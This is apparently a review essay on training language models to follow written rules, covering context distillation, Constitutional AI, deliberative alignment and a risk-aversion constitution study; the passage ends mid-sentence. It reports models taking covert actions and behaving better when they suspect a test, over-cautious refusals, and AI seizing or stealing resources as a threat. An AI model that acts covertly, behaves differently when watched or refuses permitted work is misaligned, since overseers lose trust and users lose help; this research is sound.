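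Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of good behavior depend on a few shared tendencies, such as a general tendency to be honest. If so, training in one field would strengthen a tendency that also affects behavior in others. They found some support for this before training any models. Scores on different alignment evaluations tended to rise and fall together across a range of OpenAI models, though the average correlation was only about 0.1. They also acknowledge that evaluations that depend on the same tendency may not be out of distribution, even if they look different.

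The refusals also suggest that the training made the model somewhat more cautious in general, including in places where the criteria may not have called for caution. In everyday conversations, the trait-trained model refused 2.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent for the baseline. The extra refusals don't account for the main result, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

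For a developer who wants an honest model, a stronger disposition toward honesty may be more useful than a rule about medical citations. But a general disposition to behave well is much less useful when the rule is specific or unusual, such as which harmless requests about crime to answer in full, because it doesn't determine where the line falls. To test whether the reward taught the rule or only strengthened a general disposition, researchers would need to reward a rule that a model already disposed to behave well would have no other reason to follow, then test the model on closely matched cases on either side of the rule's boundary.

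## A rule as a text the model learns to follow without seeing it

The simplest way to make a language model follow a written rule is to put the rule in its prompt. But the model then has to process the rule in every conversation, and a long rule leaves less room for other text. Developers have therefore looked for ways to remove the rule from the prompt while keeping its effect.

### Context distillation

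Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced context distillation. Their text contained no explicit rules. It consisted of 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. If C is this text and X is any other text, training minimizes

KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X)).

Here the teacher, p₀, is the original model with C in its prompt. The student, p_θ, starts as the same model but is not given C.

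Training directly on C would have a different effect from context distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the predictions it makes with C in its prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next, whereas a model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common but doesn't predict that a new text will begin with 64.

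Suppose the rule is "Give all measurements in metric units". If a user asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is, the teacher answers "330 meters", and training pushes the student toward the same answer without showing it the rule. The student could learn to use metric units everywhere, only for heights, or only for places in Europe, since this answer fits all three.

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) extended the technique to detailed task instructions. The teacher wrote out its reasoning before answering, but the student learned to give only the final answer, either from the input alone or with a much shorter prompt. On ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of how closely its wording matched reference answers. The student scored 9.0 before training, when it had no way to know what the task was, and 34.7 afterwards, closing about three quarters of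 the gap between it and the teacher.

The student learns from the teacher's answers, so it can gain only from parts of the text that change those answers. Snell and colleagues tested this by distilling explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong. The more a task's explanations had helped the teacher, the more they tended to help the student (correlation of 0.75).

Developers still use the method. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) calls safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for it, because they otherwise have to stay in the model's context for as long as the model is in use. The rule can also be exact, as in a later experiment that distilled a constitution about how much risk to accept. According to *Doc-to-LoRA*, a language model told to ask about the text typically writes the training questions. Questions about a rule mostly concern cases where it applies, so the student could get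 too little training on cases where it doesn't. Yang and colleagues trained students to criticize President Bob's environmental policies, and the students had the most trouble with his other policies, which they were not supposed to criticize.

### A student that follows the wrong cue

Another experiment by Snell and colleagues shows how a student can learn the teacher's answers but not what those answers depended on. The researchers gave each of four classification tasks an index number. The teacher saw a task's full instructions, while the student saw only its index. After training, the researchers reassigned the indices, trained the student again, and tested it on the new assignments.

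Suppose index 0 means "classify the sentiment" and index 1 means "say whether this is about sports". If index 0 always comes with film reviews and index 1 with news articles, the student can ignore the index and choose the task from the kind of text. To detect this, the researchers also gave the student inputs with the wrong index. A student that follows the index should then do badly at the task that usually goes with that kind of text.

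| Model | Accuracy with the right index | Accuracy with the wrong index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 81 | – |
| Student before training | 49 | 48 |
| Student trained with each index on its own kind of text | 68 | 61 |
| Student trained with each index on all kinds of text | 70 | 16 |

The two trained students would have scored 68 and 70 percent on an ordinary test, but the first was mostly reacting to the kind of text. Mixing the inputs largely solved the problem without changing the instructions or the teacher.

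Distillation can also transfer behavior that the text doesn't demonstrate. None of the 14 conversations in the 2021 prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompt made larger models better at choosing the less harmful of two responses. Askell and colleagues call this a form of generalization. Presumably, the conversations suggested a kind of character, and the model had already learned from pretraining how such a character behaves. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many tests, although people who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted version about 53 percent of the time.

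Askell and colleagues also saw a limit. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but feared that it would imitate its training data and only seem honest. For instance, it might imply that it can book a flight because a helpful person could.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used written principles in place of human judgments about which responses are harmful. They wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages and described their selection as fairly ad hoc. Under one principle, the model picks the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

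The first stage is critique and revision. A model trained only to be helpful gets a request, such as how to get into a neighbor's wifi, and typically complies. The program then picks a principle at random and prompts the model to criticize its answer using that principle, then to rewrite it. The new version might say that this would invade the neighbor's privacy. The program does this four times for each of 182,831 requests. Finally, a pretrained model trains on the requests and the rewritten answers, without the principles or the critiques.

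In the second stage, this new model writes two answers to each request. Another language model reads both answers along with a randomly chosen principle and estimates which answer is better. These estimates train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Human judgments still determine what counts as helpful.

The student doesn't see the principles in either stage. It learns first from answers and then from a score, so Constitutional AI combines two of the routes already described and starts both from a written text.

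Raters who talked to the resulting models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights, found them less harmful than models trained on human feedback about harm. The models also explained their objections instead of giving evasive answers, and the raters had been told to prefer such explanations. But the test conversations were similar to those used in training, so they provide little evidence of how the models would behave in unfamiliar situations.

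Some results suggest that the wording of the principles mattered less than one might expect. Using more principles in the first stage did not noticeably improve the revised answers' harmlessness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful, and large models did almost as well when told to revise without a critique. The model probably already had a workable idea of harm, and any of the principles could prompt it to use that idea. The wording still had some effect. When the researchers rewrote the principles to discourage accusatory answers, the model seemed to become milder, although they judged this only by reading samples.

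After too much reinforcement learning, the model began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to provocative questions. Similar surface behavior appears with rubrics.

### One general principle or many specific ones

If a model already has an idea of harm, it may not need a long list of principles. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with 175 billion weights using a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". For comparison, they trained another using specific principles against five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation and self-replication, risk-seeking, and insistence on having an identity.

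The tests used questions such as whether the AI would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The general reward model preferred the harmless answer almost as reliably as the specific one did. It was also better at recognizing ordinary harmful responses than a reward model trained on human feedback. Kundu and colleagues then used the general reward model to train an assistant, which human raters found nearly as harmless as one trained on principles that address harm directly. It also expressed much less desire for power. Smaller models did not generalize this way.

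*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes up Kundu and colleagues' own objection that the model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its pretraining data. The model may favor perspectives that are common in those data, and developers may find this hard to detect before release. So although the rule appears to reach many cases that its text never mentions, the experiment shows more about how far the model's existing concept extends than about what the model learned from the principle. A developer with an unusual view of what is good for humanity would still have got the model's view.

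Specific principles gave finer control over particular harms, where the written text should matter most. All the tests of power and survival also concerned what models say about themselves. Kundu and colleagues avoid claiming that the models have desires. A model that denies wanting power might still act differently as an agent.

### Which principles trained models follow

Neither study measured how well a trained assistant follows each principle in its constitution. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with a small open model in *C3AI*. They used 58 principles from Anthropic's early constitution to choose between responses in 11,230 conversations, and trained the model on the choices. The trained and original models then each answered 300 new requests from the same collection. For each principle, a judge model picked the answer that fitted it better.

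The trained model won only 45.5 percent of these comparisons on average, where 50 percent would mean no change. These are the three highest and three lowest results:

| Principle | Worded as | Trained model preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | something to avoid | 62.7 |
| Caution about medical advice | something to avoid | 62.0 |
| Minimal assumptions about the user | something to avoid | 60.3 |
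| Friendly response | something to do | 25.7 |
| Humanity first | something to do | 24.7 |
| Ethical sensitivity | something to avoid | 23.3 |

Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that the models do well on negatively worded, specific principles and poorly on positive, abstract ones. They suggest that models follow rules rigidly, while people adapt them to the context. The scores mostly fit this pattern. Eight of the ten highest-scoring principles are worded negatively and eight of the ten lowest are worded positively, but the lowest of all is negative. Also, a principle about being friendly is hardly more abstract than one about avoiding assumptions.

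The trained model improved on all three of the study's safety benchmarks. It was safer when users tried to misuse it and refused fewer harmless requests. So it had learned something useful, even though its answers matched the written principles slightly less well on average than the original model's. A developer who saw only the benchmarks might have concluded that the constitution had worked as written.

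The win rates warrant caution. Each principle guided the choice in only about 190 training conversations. Principles can also conflict, so an answer that gains on caution may lose on friendliness. And the judge was a small model, Llama-3-8B. In an earlier part of the study, it agreed with people about 67 percent of the time on which of two responses was more helpful. The average win rate is so close to 50 percent that a better judge might have put it on the other side of 50, but judging errors are less likely to explain a win rate of 23 percent.

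The best wording for selecting answers also differed from the wording the trained model followed best. The judge's choices between responses were more likely to match human preferences when it used positively worded principles. Success at choosing answers according to a text doesn't guarantee success at producing good answers without it.

### Training a character

More recent constitutions often describe who the model should be instead of how to compare two answers. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of this approach in *Open Character Training*. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters including a humorous, a poetic, a loving and a malicious one. The humorous constitution includes a statement that the assistant is not afraid to tease gently.

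A teacher model answers a set of questions with the constitution in its prompt, and the student answers the same questions without the constitution. Training then makes the student more likely to give the teacher's answers and less likely to give its own. This is close to context distillation, but the student is also trained away from its own answers, and the teacher is a different, larger model.

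The student then trains on text it has written in its new character, including 10,000 reflections on itself and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. One model, trained to be relaxed, wrote a biography of itself that listed "eight guiding principles", including staying calm. Maiya and colleagues describe such passages as restatements of the constitution. They also want the model to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. This makes later behavior harder to trace to its source, because the student learns from its own elaborations as well as from the teacher's answers.

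The researchers measured the result without asking the model to describe itself. They told it to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and not to say which. A judge then guessed the choice from the model's answer to an ordinary question. They repeated this 25,000 times to rank about 150 traits. The average correlation between the three student models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same constitutions, so the models had moved toward the same characters.

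The researchers also used adversarial prompts meant to break superficial role-play. The trained models kept their character more reliably than models that had the character described in their prompt, and more reliably than models under activation steering, which changes a network's internal activity while it generates text. This is good evidence that the behavior doesn't depend on a text that a user can override. It is weaker evidence about rules, because most of these constitutions concern manner. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all decline, each in its own style. A model can keep its style under adversarial prompts without being able to work out what a principle requires in an unfamiliar case.

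### Training on reasoning that cites the rule

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes Constitutional AI for using a specification only to produce training labels, so that knowledge of the specification itself "is thereby lost to the model". The model has to reconstruct the rule from examples, and it has to answer at once, without time to think through a borderline case. OpenAI tried to solve both problems in its o-series models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

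1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives requests along with the relevant part of the safety specification, and writes reasoning that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A grader with access to the specification filters the results.
3. The specification is removed from the prompts, and the model trains on both the reasoning and the answers.
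4. Reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning, with a score from a grader that can read the specification.

The second and third steps are context distillation, except that OpenAI keeps the teacher's reasoning, which contains pieces of the rule, whereas Snell and colleagues discarded it. The student therefore learns to recall and apply the relevant policy, as well as to give the resulting answer. Another way to keep the rule's text in training is to use documents that explain it, as Anthropic has done.

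OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The o1 model was better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. Training that just makes a model more cautious usually leads it to refuse more requests of both kinds, so doing better on both suggests that o1 distinguishes them more accurately. But the models differed in many other ways, including the ability to reason at length, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the specification from that of reasoning in general.

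OpenAI also reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios, but its announcement does not explain how these differed from the training data. The commentator Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that existing attacks were designed against models that don't reason about their policies. A model can do well against those attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones aimed at its reasoning.

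Other researchers have found similar benefits in open models. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that models trained only to refuse rely on superficial shortcuts and often fail against unfamiliar attacks, and that training them to reason from written guidelines made them significantly safer in those cases. The best of several answers from a refusal-trained model was also often safe, which the paper treats as a sign that the model had the necessary knowledge but used it inconsistently. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because drawing more answers raises the chance that at least one is safe.

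A model may need few examples to learn to follow a rule without seeing it. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues trained reasoning models on 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies, and safety improved by an average of 40 percent across four benchmarks. A thousand examples seem too few to teach a detailed policy from scratch, so they more likely taught the models to use ideas about safety that they already had.

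### Unsafe answers and the original model

A model can learn to reason about safety policies and still give unsafe answers. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* by training six small student models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on reasoning from several larger models.

Larger teachers gave safer answers to the training requests, but some were worse than smaller teachers at making a particular student safe. A student evidently doesn't just inherit its teacher's grasp of the policy.

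The students were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first received an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe answers often still came with the kind of reasoning the students had learned.

Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the failures came from the original model each student was trained from. They used KL divergence to measure how far the student's word probabilities had moved from the original's, and found that they had moved less, on average, for unsafe answers. The two models' internal activity at the end of an answer was also more similar when the answer was unsafe, and this similarity separated safe answers from unsafe ones more clearly than KL divergence did.

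They then used the finding to select answers, drawing eight and keeping the one whose internal activity was least like the original model's. This lowered the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 28 to 35 percent, depending on the benchmark, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. Choosing at random made almost no difference. Picking the answer the student was most certain about raised the rate considerably, so the students were often more confident in their unsafe answers than in their safe ones.

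The selection method shows that similarity to the original model predicts unsafe answers, but not that it causes them. Safety training teaches a distinctive style of response, with references to policies and a refusal at the end. The original model would not have written in that style, so an unsafe answer would tend to look more like the original simply because it lacks the style. The students were also small and had learned from other models' reasoning, whereas OpenAI's method trains a model on its own. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that learning to reason about a rule replaces a model's earlier habits.

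### Covert actions and recognizing a test

Most of this work concerns requests that a model should refuse, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) applies deliberative alignment to the model's own conduct. The specification prohibits covert actions, which include deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. For example, a model might hide from its user that it has broken an instruction.

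After training, OpenAI's models took covert actions much less often, even in environments unlike those used for training, but did not stop entirely. Their reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behavior, and that models behaved worse when they were less aware. The researchers could not rule out that awareness of being tested accounted for part of the improvement.

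This is a difficult confound because two rules, "take no covert actions" and "take no covert actions when somebody may be checking", predict the same results. Using more varied test environments doesn't separate them if the model recognizes those as tests too. Researchers need to change what the model believes about being tested while keeping the rest of the situation the same. They can make scenarios more realistic or alter the passages in the model's reasoning that mention a test.

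A model that mentions testing in its reasoning would not necessarily have misbehaved otherwise, just as a person who notices a security camera in a shop may not have planned to steal. A model may also recognize a test without writing this down, so reasoning that never mentions a test doesn't prove that the model believed the situation was real.

### Whether the recited rule drives the answer

A model can quote a policy, apply it to the request and reach the matching answer even if the policy did not determine that answer. It could have chosen the answer based on other features of the request and written a justification that fits. Training on reasoning and answers together rewards the model for producing both, whether or not the answer depends on the reasoning.

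There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to its final answer. In Constitutional AI, mistaken critiques preceded better answers. Qwen3-32B often gave the correct total for a sum after writing incorrect steps. The students in the 2026 study sometimes reasoned about safety and then gave an unsafe answer.

But a model's reasoning can still affect its answer, because the model generates each word based on the words before it. Reasoning also helps most where we would expect it to if it affected the answer, such as on requests whose purpose isn't obvious at first.

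An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by changing the rule as the model recites it. Suppose developers train a model on a policy that it may approve refunds of up to $40 without asking a manager. A customer asks for $50 back, and the model begins its reasoning by reciting the limit. The researchers replace "$40" with "$60" and let the model continue. If it approves the refund, its answer depends on the recited rule. If it still refers the customer to a manager, its answer depends on something else, perhaps a limit stored in its weights or a general tendency toward caution with money.

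Another approach is to compare models trained with and without such reasoning. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* trained a model with 120 billion weights on material about a constitution, and varied whether the material included blocks of deliberation. According to its title, the presence of the content drives alignment. If that holds more widely, models may gain a good deal from reading about their rules, even without examples of reasoning from them.

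A model whose answers depend on the rule it recites may still apply that rule in a way its developers would reject. Zvi distinguishes between knowing the details of a rule and following it the way its developers would want, and fears that deliberative alignment mainly helps with the first. Similarly, telling an employee to slow down and check the manual prevents careless mistakes if they share the manual's purpose, but an employee with a different purpose can read it to find out what it doesn't forbid.

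## An exact rule tested in unfamiliar formats: the risk-aversion experiment

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models on constitutions that include a formula for choosing between gambles. A tester can use the formula to calculate the right choice in any situation and compare it with the model's. This makes the results easier to check than those for a trait like being non-judgmental, because people can disagree about whether a refusal was judgmental.

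### The formula and two simpler habits

The formula gives the utility, or value to the model, of gaining x dollars:

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x).

Utility rises from −1 at $0 to −0.37 at $100 and −0.00005 at $1,000, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The model should weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and pick the option with the highest total.

For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the total is 0.5 × (−0.368) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.684. The certain sum with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The model should therefore prefer this gamble to a sure $37, but not to a sure $39.

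These are the four examples that appear in some of the constitutions, with the value of each gamble under the formula:

| Safe option | Gamble | Average payoff | Worth under the formula | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $38 | safe |
| $5 | 75% chance of $600 | $450 | $138 | gamble |
| $3,000 | 10% chance of $100,000 | $10,000 | $11 | safe |
| $150 | 95% chance of $2,000 | $1,900 | $300 | gamble |

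A model that always takes the safe option gets the first and third rows right, while one that always picks the higher average payoff gets the other two right.

Like the gamble in the third row, a 10 percent chance of a trillion dollars would be worth only $11. This is why Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend this type of formula as a safeguard in case an AI system turns out to have goals its developers didn't intend. If such a system valued resources in proportion to their amount and had an even chance of seizing everything, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to get it to cooperate. Under the formula, it would cooperate in exchange for a 51 percent chance of $394. But too much caution can make the system prefer small, safe thefts. With 0.1 in the formula instead of 0.01, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success than cooperate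 for the 51 percent chance of $394.

Most current models are far from this target. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that leading models mostly choose the option with the higher average payoff. Rewording the question or changing the answer format made almost no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6, while Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and less stable. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to the fact that they calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on the question's wording. If training replaced that calculation with the new formula, the model's choices should be just as stable.

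### Training on situations and training on menus

Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 first-person versions of the constitution. Each describes a cautious character, gives the formula, states that the model writes out the calculation before it chooses, and limits the caution to the model's own resources.

They then used a form of context distillation in which the student writes the answers and the teacher, with the constitution in its prompt, scores them token by token. The student answered 960 open-ended questions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20 percent raise. None of the questions involved a choice from a menu of gambles with numerical probabilities.

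The baselines, by contrast, trained on such menus. They come from Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, who also built the benchmark. There are three:

- supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers that apply the formula;
- tie training, which replaces 300 of those answers with ones to questions where the best options are exactly equal;
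- direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses 600 pairs of answers and makes the answer that follows the formula more likely relative to one that maximizes the average payoff.

All three use small sums. Zhang and colleagues had tested whether the caution would carry over to astronomically large sums, and it did in part. The small model Qwen3-8B chose the cautious option 2 percent of the time before training and about 70 percent after supervised fine-tuning or tie training. But the menu format stayed the same, so the result doesn't show whether the models had learned the formula or a way of answering menus.

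### Results on the original menus

Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen models and two of Google's open Gemma models. The table shows the percentage of the benchmark's menus on which each model followed the formula, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Untrained | Average of 12 students | Best student | Its teacher | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 48.7 | 53.7 | 84.6 | 69.1 |
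| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 85.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7 | 77.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8 | 68.6 | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.6 |

All four models could follow the constitution when it was in the prompt, but only the Gemma students seemed to have learned it. A developer would probably have given up on Qwen based on this evidence.

The altered formats reversed that impression.

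### Five altered formats

Each new format changed one feature of the benchmark. The decision was part of a larger piece of work, the model had to act through a software tool, or words such as "likely" replaced the numerical probabilities. In the allocation test, the model had to say what percentage of a budget to put into a gamble. The last test used gambles near the rule's boundary that the formula accepts but would refuse if its 0.01 were changed to 0.1.

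For each model, Dhoot and colleagues tested the student that had done best on the menus. The table compares that student with the baseline that had the highest average over the first four formats. The numbers are percentages of right answers.

| Model and training | Within a larger task | Tool | Words | Allocation | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, constitution | 86 | 97 | 100 | 75 | 97 |
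| Qwen3.5-9B, tie training | 46 | 59 | 77 | 45 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, constitution | 97 | 100 | 97 | 86 | 98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tie training | 57 | 59 | 83 | 0 | 81 |
| Gemma-4-12B, constitution | 67 | 90 | 95 | 56 | 59 |
| Gemma-4-12B, supervised fine-tuning | 90 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B, constitution | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B, tie training | 97 | 99 | 91 | 45 | 100 |

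Over the first four formats, the Qwen students averaged 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for the Qwen baselines. The Gemma students averaged 0.77 and 0.75, lower than the best Gemma baselines, which averaged 0.85 and 0.83.

The boundary test is weak evidence by itself, because the gamble is always the right choice there and all four untrained models scored 100 percent. But the Qwen students also turned down bad gambles in the other formats. Neither "always play safe" nor "take the higher average" could produce both results, so together they are the experiment's best evidence that a student had learned the rule.

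The allocation scores are less reliable. The scoring program compares the model's percentage with the right answer, an over-cautious answer and 100 percent. The right answer was always between 8 and 69 percent, and a reply of "50 percent" always counts as correct. The Qwen3.5-9B model trained with DPO scored 73 percent on this test, with a median allocation of 50 percent and a typical answer of five tokens. The two Qwen students were probably calculating, since they wrote thousands of tokens and their median allocation was 16 percent, close to the median right answer of 13 percent.

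That may also explain their poor results on the menus. Under the benchmark's prompt, models must think briefly and return only the label of their choice, without explaining their calculations. The altered formats did not use this prompt. A student that follows the formula only when it can write out the arithmetic would do badly on the menus and well elsewhere. The teachers coped with the same restrictions, but they had the constitution in their prompt. Dhoot and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could do by removing the restrictions from the menu prompt.

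### Baselines that copied the template

On the allocation test, several baselines reused the answer template from their training examples and put the whole budget into the gamble. After either supervised fine-tuning or tie training, the larger Qwen model typically gave a nine-token answer of this kind, and neither version got any allocation right. These models had learned the format of a worked answer but could not work out the answer in a new setting.

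The Qwen baselines were at a disadvantage, though. Their training examples put the calculation in a separate channel for private reasoning, which the researchers switched off for these tests. They had also trained with the benchmark's prompt, which was missing from the altered formats. The Gemma baselines, which trained on visible calculations without that prompt, did much better. The gap between the two methods on Qwen may therefore be due as much to this setup as to constitutions.

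The smaller Gemma model's results suggest that worked answers can teach the rule too. After supervised fine-tuning on menus alone, the model scored at least 90 percent in the first three altered formats and 100 percent near the boundary.

The comparison also favors the constitution because each student is the best of 12, while each baseline is a single run. The researchers chose the students by their menu scores before running the new tests, so results on those tests didn't affect the choice. Even so, a method with 12 attempts has more chances to produce a good model than a method with one.

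The gambles were all hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that such choices may not predict how much risk a model takes when it acts as an agent.

### A student that learned caution without the calculation

The larger Gemma student had the highest menu score and was perfect in three of the new formats. But near the boundary it refused all 64 gambles, when it should have accepted all of them. It was also over-cautious on all 64 allocations, usually answering "0" without calculating.

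Its teacher got every boundary question right, so the constitution wasn't the problem. The untrained model had also answered the allocation questions immediately, typically with "100". Training appears to have changed the answer but not the habit of answering without working it out. The smaller Gemma student did about as badly near the boundary as its teacher (59 and 58 percent), so it may have copied the teacher's mistakes.

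Wen, Liu and colleagues saw a similar collapse in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (2026) when they distilled a safety constitution into a small model that handles text and images. The model's answers became short, formulaic and over-cautious. They attribute this partly to the teacher, whose answers became shorter and more cautious once it had the constitution, and partly to a training objective that heavily penalizes the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also reports that students' answers get shorter as their teacher's prompt becomes more informative.

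This only partly explains the Gemma result. The Gemma teacher typically wrote 764 tokens on the allocation questions, so the student didn't get its brevity from those answers. The Qwen students were trained the same way but wrote much longer answers than the untrained models.

The larger Gemma student's choices fit the formula mainly when its own computing time was at stake, where the rate rose from 23 to 81 percent. With a user's money it rose only from 21 to 26 percent, and with human lives it stayed at 15. Dhoot and colleagues describe this as weaker transfer. But under the constitution, the model's caution applies to its own resources, so not using the formula elsewhere may be correct, and the student may have learned where the rule applies better than how to apply it. The tie-trained version of the same model, which had no such instruction, applied the formula to a user's money 81 percent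 of the time.

### Wording, examples and amount of training

The 12 constitutions differ in style, in the number of worked examples, and in whether they list the formula's values at sample amounts. Declarative versions describe the character, as in "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". Procedural versions describe what the model does in a given situation, and begin with phrases such as "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control".

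Declarative wording raised the menu scores of all four models, by 4 to 6 points for three and by 23 points for the larger Gemma model (from 57 to 80 percent). The teachers did about equally well with either wording, so the difference came from what the students learned.

It is less clear that declarative wording taught the rule better. The benchmark also has a set of menus that test for too much caution. The untrained larger Gemma model was right on 82 percent of them, its procedural students on 74 percent and its declarative students on 67 percent. So on this model, describing the character made the students more cautious in general, even where gambling is correct under the formula. The student with the highest score on the main menus, which also refused every gamble near the boundary, had the lowest score on this set, 62 percent. Choosing the best of 12 students by main menu score evidently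 selected the most cautious one.

Adding worked examples to the constitution usually did not help. The larger Gemma model averaged 77 percent on the main menus with no examples, 61 percent with two and 68 percent with four. Listing the formula's values had mixed effects.

The amount of training mattered most. The best student of the smaller Gemma model followed the formula on 20 percent of the menus after 4 million tokens of its own answers, and on 83 percent after 8 million. Stopping at 2 million would have made the method look barely effective on Gemma. The smaller Qwen model peaked after 1 or 2 million tokens and then declined slightly.

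Three control constitutions show that the content mattered as well as the training. Training on a risk-seeking version brought both Gemma models' scores on the menus close to zero. Training on a constitution for the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, which does not mention risk, left the models much closer to their starting scores.

### More preference for immediate reward

The students also became more likely to say that they would prefer a reward now to a larger one later. These are the percentages of such answers:

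| Model | Untrained | Average of 12 students | Mineral-keeper control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55 | 68 | 63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 33 | 72 | 53 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 25 | 43 | 28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7 | 26 | 6 |

The control suggests that on Qwen, much of the change could come from distilling any character. On Gemma, the change seems to come from the constitution's content, although the core text doesn't mention waiting or delay. A person who prefers modest, reliable pay to an unlikely large payout might also want the money sooner, and the Gemma students may have learned that broader character along with the attitude to risk.

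## Whether teaching the reasons for a rule helps it reach new cases

Most rules have a reason behind them, even though few have a formula that settles every new case. Suppose a clinic trains a phone assistant on the rule "Don't give out test results over the phone". In every training call, nobody has checked the caller's identity, and the result is bad news. These calls fit two possible reasons for the rule. It might protect privacy, since anyone could be calling, or it might ensure that patients hear bad news from a doctor.

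The clinic then puts the assistant on its website, which the rule doesn't mention. A patient who has logged in asks about a worrying result. If the rule exists to protect privacy, the assistant can answer, because the login shows who is asking. If it exists to avoid breaking bad news remotely, the assistant should suggest an appointment.

The argument for teaching reasons has three premises:

1. The examples that developers train a model on usually fit several principles, which disagree about new cases.
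2. Stating the reason for the examples picks out one of these principles.
3. A model that has learned the reason will act on it in new cases.

If all three premises hold, a model that learns the reason along with the examples should generalize from them as its developers intended. The first premise is hard to dispute. For example, networks trained on the same sentences learned different grammatical rules depending on the random seed. The other two premises need evidence.

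### Explanations that break a tie

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), researchers trained simulated agents to pick the odd one out from a group of objects. During training, the same object differed from the others in color, shape and texture, so agents could find it by any of these features. In the test, one object differed in color, another in shape and another in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color, the simplest feature. Other agents also had to predict an explanation that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. They chose by that feature more than 85 percent of the time, although the reward did not favor it.

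*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports the same pattern in learners that didn't act during training, which is closer to how language models learn from text.

These results support the second premise, but only in an easy case. The explanations named the feature to use, so they were closer to stating the rule than to giving a reason for it.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

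In a harder experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, on conversations in which the assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable or American things, or just because they like cream cheese.

Before the conversations, each copy trained on generated documents that explained the preferences. One set attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other to American values. Researchers call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

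Both models trained on the same cheese conversations but generalized differently. The first preferred more affordable options in art, transportation and fashion. The second agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

That last comparison matters, because documents in favor of affordability might make a model prefer cheap things whatever it later learns about cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured whether the documents and the conversations did more together than the sum of their separate effects. If T is how often a model expresses the value, the measure is

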